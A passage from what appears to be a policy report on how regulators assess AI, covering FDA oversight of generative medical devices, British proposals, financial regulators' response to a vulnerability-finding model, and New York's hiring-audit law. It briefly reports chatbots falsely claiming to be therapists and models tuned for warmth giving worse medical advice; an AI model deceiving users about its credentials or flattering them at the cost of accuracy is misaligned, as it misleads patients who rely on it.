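None of these studies can show what recent staff losses have done. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said device reviewers would be spared. Both recall studies stop in 2024. In Ren's sample the median recall came 458 days after authorisation, so recalls of devices the FDA reviewed just after the cuts would have begun to build up only in the second half of 2026. The FDA's list grew by 163 devices in the past year, compared with 253 authorisations in 2024. The difference could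 reflect slower reviews, fewer applications or a lag in updating the list.

### Chatbots with no declared medical purpose

Intended use works well as a boundary when the maker wants to sell a medical product. A general-purpose chatbot has no intended medical use, even if it answers many medical questions. Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit, according to MedTech Dive. At a November 2025 meeting of the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, experts raised concerns about people turning to chatbots for mental health support. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the committee that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. In one study, nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for their mental health.

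The boundary also shapes what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises them, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market stay just outside what the FDA regulates, for example by handling paperwork, because nobody wants to be the "guinea pig". This keeps some risky products away from patients, but it may also keep out useful ones, and the FDA gets little practice reviewing such tools.

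In January 2026 the FDA said it would not enforce device rules against certain software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, provided that the recommendation is "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't explain how developers should decide when it is. Developers will make that judgement themselves, at least at first.

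The FDA returned to the subject in August with a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which asked for comments and made no rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper doesn't settle whether a particular generative function counts as a device, the question many developers care about most.

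Part of the difficulty is that a conversation can shift from informing a patient to directing her care. She might ask about a drug's side effects, then describe her own symptoms, and end up with advice to stop taking it. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering how to assess whole conversations, and whether telling people to talk to their doctor makes such advice any less directive. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that hundreds of patients, providers and firms sent in comments.

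### Models that the device maker does not control

Many generative devices will run on another company's model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what that company may influence, including when the model refuses to answer, its content policies and which version is running. A hospital's prescribing agent could therefore start refusing more questions about opioids overnight, even though the firm that sold it had changed nothing.

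Change plans don't solve this, because the maker must describe specific changes in advance and cannot describe an update it doesn't know about. The FDA has asked for ideas on how makers might detect and respond to such updates, for instance through technical controls or contracts with the model's owner. A contract that fixed the version for a few years would help, but the maker would forgo improvements and security fixes.

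The FDA would judge the finished device rather than the model alone. This is sensible, since the device is what reaches patients, but it would make some faults in the model hard to see. To address this, the agency has proposed a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer gives it confidential information that device makers can cite in their applications without seeing. The FDA already does something similar with drugs. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the master file to a gel capsule maker telling the agency what is in the capsule but keeping the recipe from the drug company.

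A file on a language model would be harder to check than one on a capsule. A capsule has a fixed recipe that a chemist can check, whereas the model's file would mostly contain the developer's own test results, so FDA reviewers would need to know which tests were missing. A large AI company also may not bother to file if medical devices are a tiny market for it. The FDA has some leverage, because it can refuse a device whose maker can't support its claims, which would push makers towards developers who do file.

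### Too many possible answers

LumineticsCore sorts patients into two groups, and a reviewer can compare each result with an expert's reading. A generative device can receive almost any question and answer it in countless ways. The FDA acknowledged in its paper that its usual method, testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may not be practical for such devices (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

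Suppose testers draw 3,000 questions at random from those that patients will really ask, and find no dangerous answers. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. If the system gives a million answers a month, almost 1,000 of them could still be dangerous. The result applies only to the version tested, and only if the sample resembles real use, which nobody knows before launch.

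The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, which are standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. It would then go through what the agency calls clinical confirmation, for example through shadow deployment, in which the device handles real cases but its answers have no effect on care. The amount of evidence required would depend on how much harm a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe, and on how independently the software acts. The levels of independence are informing people, directing them, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. A prescribing agent would move to a higher level once its hospital stopped requiring a doctor's signature.

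One weakness of the comparison with doctors is that an examiner can assume ordinary human judgement in a doctor who passes a hard exam, but not in a model. Models tuned to sound warm, for instance, kept their test scores while their medical advice got worse. Shadow deployment is a better check because it uses real patients' questions, though it wouldn't show how patients react to the answers.

Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, raises a more basic objection in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Makers are supposed to set pass marks before testing, based on a specification of what the device should do, but the FDA's paper does not discuss how to write that specification for a product with varied outputs. Lenz also doubts the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency has endorsed this approach in earlier guidance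 but, in her experience, has been reluctant to use it.

The FDA is already trying a version of this in a small pilot programme called TEMPO, which lets some companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said that the goal is formal guidance. That could take years, since the agency published its first discussion paper on change plans in 2019 and its final guidance in December 2024.

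### The British proposals

The MHRA, the FDA's British counterpart, has reached many of the same conclusions. When it asked for evidence on its rules for AI, 73% of the 761 respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that two-thirds of the industry respondents said the framework restricted innovation. Both complaints can be fair if the rules delay safe products and barely address unfamiliar ones.

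The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up, published 44 recommendations in September 2026. It recommends that Britain adopt change plans like the FDA's, monitor products throughout their use, and let promising tools reach patients in stages as evidence builds up. Eastern Eye describes one version of this staged release as an "L plate" for AI, after the sign on a learner driver's car, with clinicians trying out a new model under close supervision. The MHRA would also gain powers to withdraw products that stop working and penalise their developers.

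The commission's most useful idea for general-purpose systems is to regulate by function. An AI scribe, for example, does clerical work when it listens to a consultation and writes the notes, but the same product may also suggest a diagnosis. The regulator would concentrate on the diagnosis. This would work better for products with several labelled functions than for a chatbot whose users decide what to use it for. It could also miss risks in the clerical part. About 40% of British GPs reportedly use AI scribes, and a University of Edinburgh study found that patients might be less willing to disclose things like drug use if they knew AI was processing the conversation. Even accurate notes could therefore lack information the doctor needs.

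The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, but this did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists strengthening the regulator's own capability among the ten priorities for the next year.

### Which judgements the regulators can make alone

Medical regulators are good at deciding who should use a device, which patients it could harm and how many errors are tolerable given the alternative. They can also judge the AI itself when its output is narrow enough to mark right or wrong, but only if they require clinical studies, which many cleared devices seem to lack. They could require these studies more often without any new expertise.

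For a device built on a general-purpose model, regulators depend on the developer to tell them what the model can do and when it has changed, and on hospitals to report how it behaves in use. Hospital reporting is unreliable. Academic medical centres like New York University's scrutinise AI tools closely, but a small rural hospital may have nobody to do it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at the university, told MedTech Dive that vendors ought to keep their products working well but that this is "not always happening".

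More expertise would not extend the FDA's authority. The FDA could refuse to allow a prescribing device because its maker knew too little about the underlying model, and a patient could still ask the same model, through an ordinary chatbot, whether to stop taking her pills. Only a change in the law, or in how the FDA interprets intended use, would bring that conversation under its authority.

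## What did financial regulators do when Claude Mythos appeared?

Medical regulators deal with an AI model once somebody has built it into a product for patients, but in April 2026 financial regulators had to deal with a model that could harm banks that had never used it. On 7 April Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Banks depend on a lot of old software, so criminals with a similar model might find the flaws faster than the banks could fix them.

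Anthropic said that Mythos could do this in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The company kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before other developers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, named after this programme, lists 11 outside launch partners, most of them technology companies and only one, JPMorganChase, a bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

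### The first ten days

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. They included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon, whose bank already had the model, could not attend. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He said the officials went through the cyber risks to make sure the bankers were aware of them, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

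Anthropic had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials before the launch. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told its clients that the Treasury meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". This is the firm's inference, but the timing makes it likely. The early briefing would explain how US authorities could warn banks within hours.

Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Bloomberg describes the restricted release as a sign of Anthropic's own caution, so it is unclear how much the officials influenced it.

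Other authorities had less information about Mythos. The Bank of Canada met the country's large banks on 10 April. Five days later, a source told Reuters that supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB), which oversees the euro area's biggest banks, were still gathering information about the model before questioning banks on their preparations (*ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model*, 2026). On 17 April the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, sent an advisory to every financial institution it oversees. Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI Driven Threats Implications for Financial Institutions* (2026) attributes the advisory to the launch of Mythos and OpenAI's release of a model tuned for defensive cybersecurity.

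### British oversight before Mythos

In Britain, the announcement came during an argument about whether financial regulators were doing enough about AI. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had published a report on the subject on 20 January, after an inquiry in which it wrote to AI companies and published their answers (UK Parliament, *AI in financial services*, 2025). The committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach. It wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, to run stress tests designed for AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

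A critical third party is a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Parliament created the regime in 2023 to let the Bank, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversee such suppliers directly. The PRA is the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind only the companies that the Treasury designates, and a year later it had designated none. The committee wrote that it could not see why the Treasury had been so slow.

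The regulators' replies to a parliamentary inquiry show their thinking just before Mythos appeared. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) on 1 April, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos. Parliament published her letter nine days after the announcement. She rejected the "wait and see" label and listed the Bank's work, including principles for managing model risk, a survey of AI use every two years, a consortium with industry and several rounds of meetings with firms.

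Most of that work concerned how financial firms use AI themselves. Breeden reported that they had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that would threaten the system. But an attacker with Mythos could exploit a bank that had adopted no AI at all. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole system, had named the changing cyber threat as one of four areas to monitor. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), an industry group that the Bank co-chairs, had also published two severe scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology, for firms to test themselves against.

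The committee's criticism was therefore only partly fair. The Bank had studied AI for years, but most of what Breeden listed was monitoring, consultation and guidance, which help a regulator learn without requiring firms to change much. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank would include AI scenarios in its existing exercises, but she did not promise a separate AI test.

The committee had a stronger case about the suppliers. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury replied that it was still collecting evidence and expected to make its first designations during the year. In its reply, the FCA described its existing rules on consumer protection and senior managers' responsibilities, and a service in which firms can test AI with real-world data. It said that the whole system needed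 to respond to cyber threats and that it was exploring how to contribute.

### The joint statement of 15 May

The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury made their main public response to Mythos five and a half weeks after the launch, in a joint statement that did not name the model. They wrote, without citing a test, that the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models "are already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and that these models work faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. For technical guidance they referred firms to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency, and to CMORG, which had held a webinar on the subject the day before.

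The rest of the statement covered what firms should do. Boards should understand the risk well enough to set a strategy. Spending should reflect the greater danger from systems that their makers no longer support, and firms should consider whether they have the right insurance. They should know which outside software they run, including open-source components, and be able to fix large numbers of flaws quickly. They should also restrict access to their networks and prepare to recover from an attack.

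Firms already had to do most of this, and the authorities acknowledged in a footnote that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". They set no deadline and asked firms for no reports. A well-run bank could have changed nothing in response, although the statement might have made it easier for its board to approve the budget for replacing an old system.

The authorities did draw on their own expertise in one instance, when they told firms to fix flaws faster while controlling the operational risks of doing so. Banks normally test software changes slowly because a bad one can stop payments, so a rule that only demanded speed could cause the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. A tester who knows only the model would be more likely to miss this risk.

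### What other authorities asked for

The ECB went further on 7 July, when Claudia Buch, chair of its Supervisory Board, wrote to the heads of the large banks. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), told each of them to submit an action plan by 31 October that specified measures, resources, responsibilities and completion dates. Each bank's supervisory team would follow its progress, and the ECB would compare the plans and share its conclusions. The letter also told banks to deal without delay with weaknesses that supervisors had already found, for instance in on-site inspections and a 2024 cyber stress test.

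Like the British authorities, the ECB relied on existing law. It used the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how financial firms manage technology risks. The three European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) covers banking, insurance and securities markets, and also sets out possible steps under existing law. Unlike with the British statement, a supervisor will check how each bank responds to the ECB's letter.

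In return, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to the following February and said it might adjust some inspections. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby for large banks, asked the ECB to cancel the questionnaire altogether, and to delay inspections and the tests in which hired experts simulate an attack on a bank. Although banks have an interest in lighter supervision, they had a point, because the same specialists who answer supervisors' questions also have to fix the flaws. Simulated attacks are harder to give up, since they are one of the few ways a supervisor can see whether a bank's defences work.

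Francesco Canepa of Reuters compared the ECB with the other central banks on the day of its letter. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning sensible but said of his own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts." He wanted banks and authorities to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, favoured a lighter touch for lower-risk uses of AI. Her speech was mainly about banks' adoption of AI, so it is weak evidence of how firmly the Fed was pressing them on cyber defence. Fed examiners may have asked for a great deal in private.

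Japan brought AI developers and banks together. On 24 April the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three largest banks and the chief executive of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. She told them that the threat had already arrived, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). A working group of 36 organisations followed in May. Kentaro Okasaka of Reuters reported that it included the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, that the US government would contribute, and that an executive from the bank Mizuho would chair it. The group's purpose was to reach a common understanding of the threat, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures* (2026). It gave Japanese officials direct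 access to the people who knew the models best, though those people also had a commercial interest in how the officials saw them.

Singapore took a similar route without waiting for access to any particular model. MAS met the heads of major financial institutions in early May. Tessa Oh (2026), in *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*, reported that boards had to take charge of the risk rather than leave it to their IT teams. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that the issue was "not any single model like Mythos" and that AI amplified an existing systemic risk. In July, MAS and the country's banking association, ABS (2026), announced a joint taskforce whose members had been meeting since May.

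### Access to the model

Banks with access to Mythos could use it to look for flaws in their own systems. By mid-May, large US banks were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses it had found, according to The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks*. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. After several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government, the company was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

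Banks in the euro area had no such help. Reinhard Becker of Reuters quoted Michael Theurer of Germany's central bank, who said that without access the banks could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". Theurer also worried that companies might come to depend on the state for this technology. But Frank Elderson, vice chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, said that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction." The European Commission spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic, and Spain described the talks as deadlocked, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*. Euro-area banks still had no access when Buch sent her letter in July.

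Japan got access to Mythos by asking the US Treasury. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that officials from the country's three largest banks met Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May, and that the American side said it would look favourably on their request. Before that access came through, OpenAI gave access to GPT-5.5. Katayama said on 29 May that until then "we had not had access to frontier AI" (Financial Services Agency, 2026). Four days later she announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions had Mythos as well. She said that this had been agreed with the US Treasury and that Bessent had largely kept his promise to do it in about two weeks (Financial Services Agency, 2026).

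A Japanese minister had to go through a foreign finance ministry to get Japan's banks access to Claude Mythos, a private company's product. Hiring more engineers would not have given the Financial Services Agency or the ECB access to the model.

### Which suppliers the UK has designated since

The Treasury made its first designations under the critical third parties regime on 13 July 2026, choosing Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The EU had already designated 19 suppliers under DORA by July (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, 2026).

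So the Treasury has met the half of the committee's request that concerned the main cloud providers. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the Treasury designated the companies that supply their cloud services. It has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic. The Treasury Committee welcomed the July list and said the government might have to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

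There is already some reason to consider them. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that 76% of the industry respondents in the Cambridge survey relied on OpenAI. That figure covers many countries, and a bank that used OpenAI only to draft emails would barely notice a day-long outage, unlike one that used it to process payments.

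Designation would not have helped much with Mythos. Designated companies have to run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to the regulators, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). But the oversight covers only the resilience of the services they provide to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). If the Treasury had designated Anthropic in 2025, the regulators could have asked what would happen to banks if Claude stopped working, but they would have had no obvious basis for demanding to test what a criminal could do with an unreleased model. The committee had asked for the regime to cover AI companies because banks depend on them, but Mythos was also dangerous to banks that did not depend on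 AI companies.

### What supervisors knew and what they took on trust

Supervisors could judge the condition of the banks without access to a model. They had inspection reports and, in the euro area, the results of the 2024 stress test. They knew which banks ran old systems, which suppliers many banks shared and how good their recovery plans were. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, didn't need access to a model either for the warning it published alongside the ECB's letter. The warning described how an attack could spread through common technology providers and how a loss of trust could set off runs on institutions that seemed less secure.

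US officials heard about Mythos's capabilities from Anthropic, and Japanese officials had Anthropic and OpenAI in their working group. The Bank of England had been working with the AI Security Institute on the risks that AI agents pose to financial stability. The ECB attached a list of 13 documents to its letter, mostly from cyber agencies in Europe and elsewhere, including three from Britain's NCSC. It also listed the British joint statement, which cites no test. A claim repeated by several authorities can look well supported even if they all got it from the same few sources.

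People who think the episode showed that regulators were incapable can point to this dependence. The Cambridge survey had found that most authorities collect no data on the industry's use of AI, and news reports linked that finding directly to Mythos. *AI & Banks*, from the French AI news site ActuIA, argued more sharply that the ECB had "a framework, not a tool". The ECB could order banks to run intrusion tests but could not supply the model that would make those tests realistic.

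The argument in the supervisors' defence is that they did not need Mythos. A bank should replace unsupported software and rehearse its recovery whether the attacker uses Mythos, a rival model or no AI at all. Cyber agencies are better placed than bank supervisors to study attacks, and it would be wasteful for every financial regulator to duplicate their work. Rules written for Mythos would also have dated faster than advice that applies to any model, because OpenAI had a model of reportedly similar ability within weeks.

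This defence works for the kind of action banks should take, but less well for how much of it they need. Suppose software makers publish security fixes evenly through the year, a bank installs them every 30 days, and attackers can study each fix to find the flaw it repairs. If attackers need 20 days to build an attack, about a third of the fixes go in too late, and weekly installation would solve the problem. If they need one day, about six fixes in seven go in too late even with weekly installation. The bank would then have to install fixes daily or cut its old systems off from the internet, and both are expensive and risky. To decide whether weekly installation is enough, somebody has to know how quickly the models can build an attack.

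The British authorities told firms to fix flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", and the ECB asked banks to revise their own thresholds, including for how often they install fixes. Neither said how fast was fast enough. There are good reasons for this, since banks differ and any number might soon be out of date. But it left the hardest part of the judgement to the banks, and those in the euro area could not test the model either. A bank could use the cyber agencies' general advice, but no agency could say which flaws Mythos would find in the bank's own code.

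The division of labour was sensible, but one part was missing outside the United States until somebody arranged access to the model. The division also depended on Anthropic's decision to hold the model back, which no UK regulator could have forced. Buch expected banks to act at once but gave them almost four months to write their plans, a timetable that was safe only if criminals did not get a comparable model first.

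## How have cities, provinces and local services judged AI systems?

Since July 2023, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144, which covers the automated tools that employers use to decide whom to hire or promote. Its job looks easier than that of financial supervisors outside the United States, who had to prepare banks for a model they could not examine. The law makes employers publish test results, and most of the tools only score or sort job applicants, so they are far narrower than a frontier model. But when state auditors later repeated part of the agency's work, they got a very different answer.

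Under New York City's AI hiring law, an employer that uses an AI hiring tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law.

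### How the impact ratio works

The main number in a bias audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool passes, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The audit must cover each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women.

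US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The tool in the example would fail this test, called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply with the city's law, though it might have to answer to federal regulators. The city expected that once the ratios were public, job seekers would avoid unfair tools and employers would look for better ones.

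The ratio has the advantage that an agency without engineers can check it, but it does not measure whether a tool picks good workers. A tool that tossed a coin for every applicant would score close to 1 if enough people applied. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024. The rules let auditors use "test data" when there is too little real data, and in some of these audits the auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will usually produce a good ratio whatever the tool is like.

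The audits also leave out age, disability and pregnancy, and auditors may skip any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Many audits therefore include no results for Native American applicants.

Missing answers cause a larger problem, because many applicants do not give their race or sex. Suppose a tool passes 40 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.89, and another 30 applicants left the question blank. If all 30 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 in 130 and the ratio would fall to 0.68. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that disclosed how many answers were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. That assumes all the people who didn't answer belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they resembled the applicants who answered, the figure would still be 28%.

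### Pooled data

An auditor can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 black applicants for an analyst's job, and the reverse for a warehouse job. In each job, the group that does worse has a ratio of 0.67. When the auditor pools the two jobs, the tool has passed 100 of 200 applicants from each group, a ratio of 1.

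Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) showed in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that this happens in practice. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software assesses applicants by how they play online games. The records covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Across the whole dataset, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

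The team then calculated a ratio for each position. It counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was too large to attribute to chance after correcting for the number of positions tested. By this measure, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data had an adverse impact on black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from black applicants. A smaller share, 5.3% of positions, had an adverse impact on Asian applicants.

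The records come from many countries and end before New York began enforcing its law, and only about 40% of applicants gave their race, so they can't show how common the problem is in the city. But they show that an official could confirm the arithmetic in a pooled audit and still miss a tool that disadvantages black applicants for a particular job. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure each position separately, and note that the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and separate measurement.

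### Who decides whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those a person reached. So two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The employer decides whether its tool is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

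*Null Compliance* reports that 155 students, acting as job seekers, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The paper does not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a posted audit might not use a tool at all. It might also have decided that its tool is not covered, still be looking for an auditor, or have seen the results and chosen not to publish them. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is true, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

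Employers with poor results have the most reason to decide that they are not covered. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but a published audit might supply evidence for a federal discrimination case, which could cost much more. This may partly explain why almost all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. In the larger collection from Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, but that collection also contains only what employers chose to publish.

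Even a willing employer may know little about its tool, because most employers lease their tools from a vendor, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's system or training data. New York can regulate employers in the city but not a software company based elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

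### One case or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had checked 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found 17 potential cases. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the company had posted the results properly.

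Nobody has tested the 17 possible violations in a legal proceeding, and one company may account for several of them, so the true number among those 32 could be lower. However, all 32 had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that had posted no audit.

DCWP had told the auditors that its technical capability was limited, and it had an arrangement with the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) to help evaluate tools. But it did not consult OTI or use its own formal "Enforcement Workbook" when deciding whether these companies had broken the law. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports the same failure in decisions about whether the law covered a tool.

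Finding some of the 17 problems probably took a statistician. Others could be found by patiently working through a checklist, for example to see whether an auditor was independent or a summary was on the website. The Comptroller's office, which mainly deals with how public bodies manage money, found far more problems than DCWP, the agency in charge of the law. Hiring machine-learning engineers would not have closed that gap unless DCWP had also changed how it did its reviews.

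DCWP relied mostly on complaints to find violations, but the complaints were not reaching it. The state auditors called 311, the city's helpline, posing as people with a problem with an automated hiring tool. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools, and DCWP's website did not explain how to file one. A rejected applicant also has to know that software was involved before she can complain about it.

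*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the agency could act without a complaint and rarely did.

### The agency's reply, and 2026

DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, more use of OTI's experts and closer reviews of bias audits, including demonstrations of the tools. But it would not study why complaints were so rare or set up a process for finding violations without them. It said only that it might review some of the 17 potential cases.

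The claim about evidence is weak, because an agency that loses most of the calls to its helpline and does not look for violations itself would see little evidence of non-compliance even if non-compliance were common. The point about resources is more reasonable, since DCWP also enforces the city's laws on wages, shift scheduling and misleading prices.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells Local Law 144 audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper, which advises employers, gives the same figures for the 32 companies.

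Zohran Mamdani became mayor of New York City in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the agency's early action on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that by November the mayor had expanded DCWP's budget, staff and technical capabilities, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

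In October, DCWP also proposed a rule for automated customer service, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Companies would have to tell customers promptly that they are dealing with a machine and give them a way to reach a person. This rule suits a city agency much better than a bias audit does, because an inspector can check compliance by calling the company.

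Connecticut has also moved away from audits. Its new law on automated employment tools, which applies from October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires only notices to applicants and employees. If somebody sues for discrimination, the court may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias. The state avoids having to judge hundreds of audits, but a court can judge a tool only after someone who suspects discrimination makes a claim.

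### Filing a chatbot with a Chinese province

Before a company in China can offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must file the service with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The company assesses its own service and submits the report with supporting documents. The provincial office reviews them, may try out the service, and passes the file to the national administration, which makes the final decision. A product that runs on a model that has already been through this process needs only a lighter registration with the local office. By the end of 2024 the administration counted 302 filed services and 105 local registrations.

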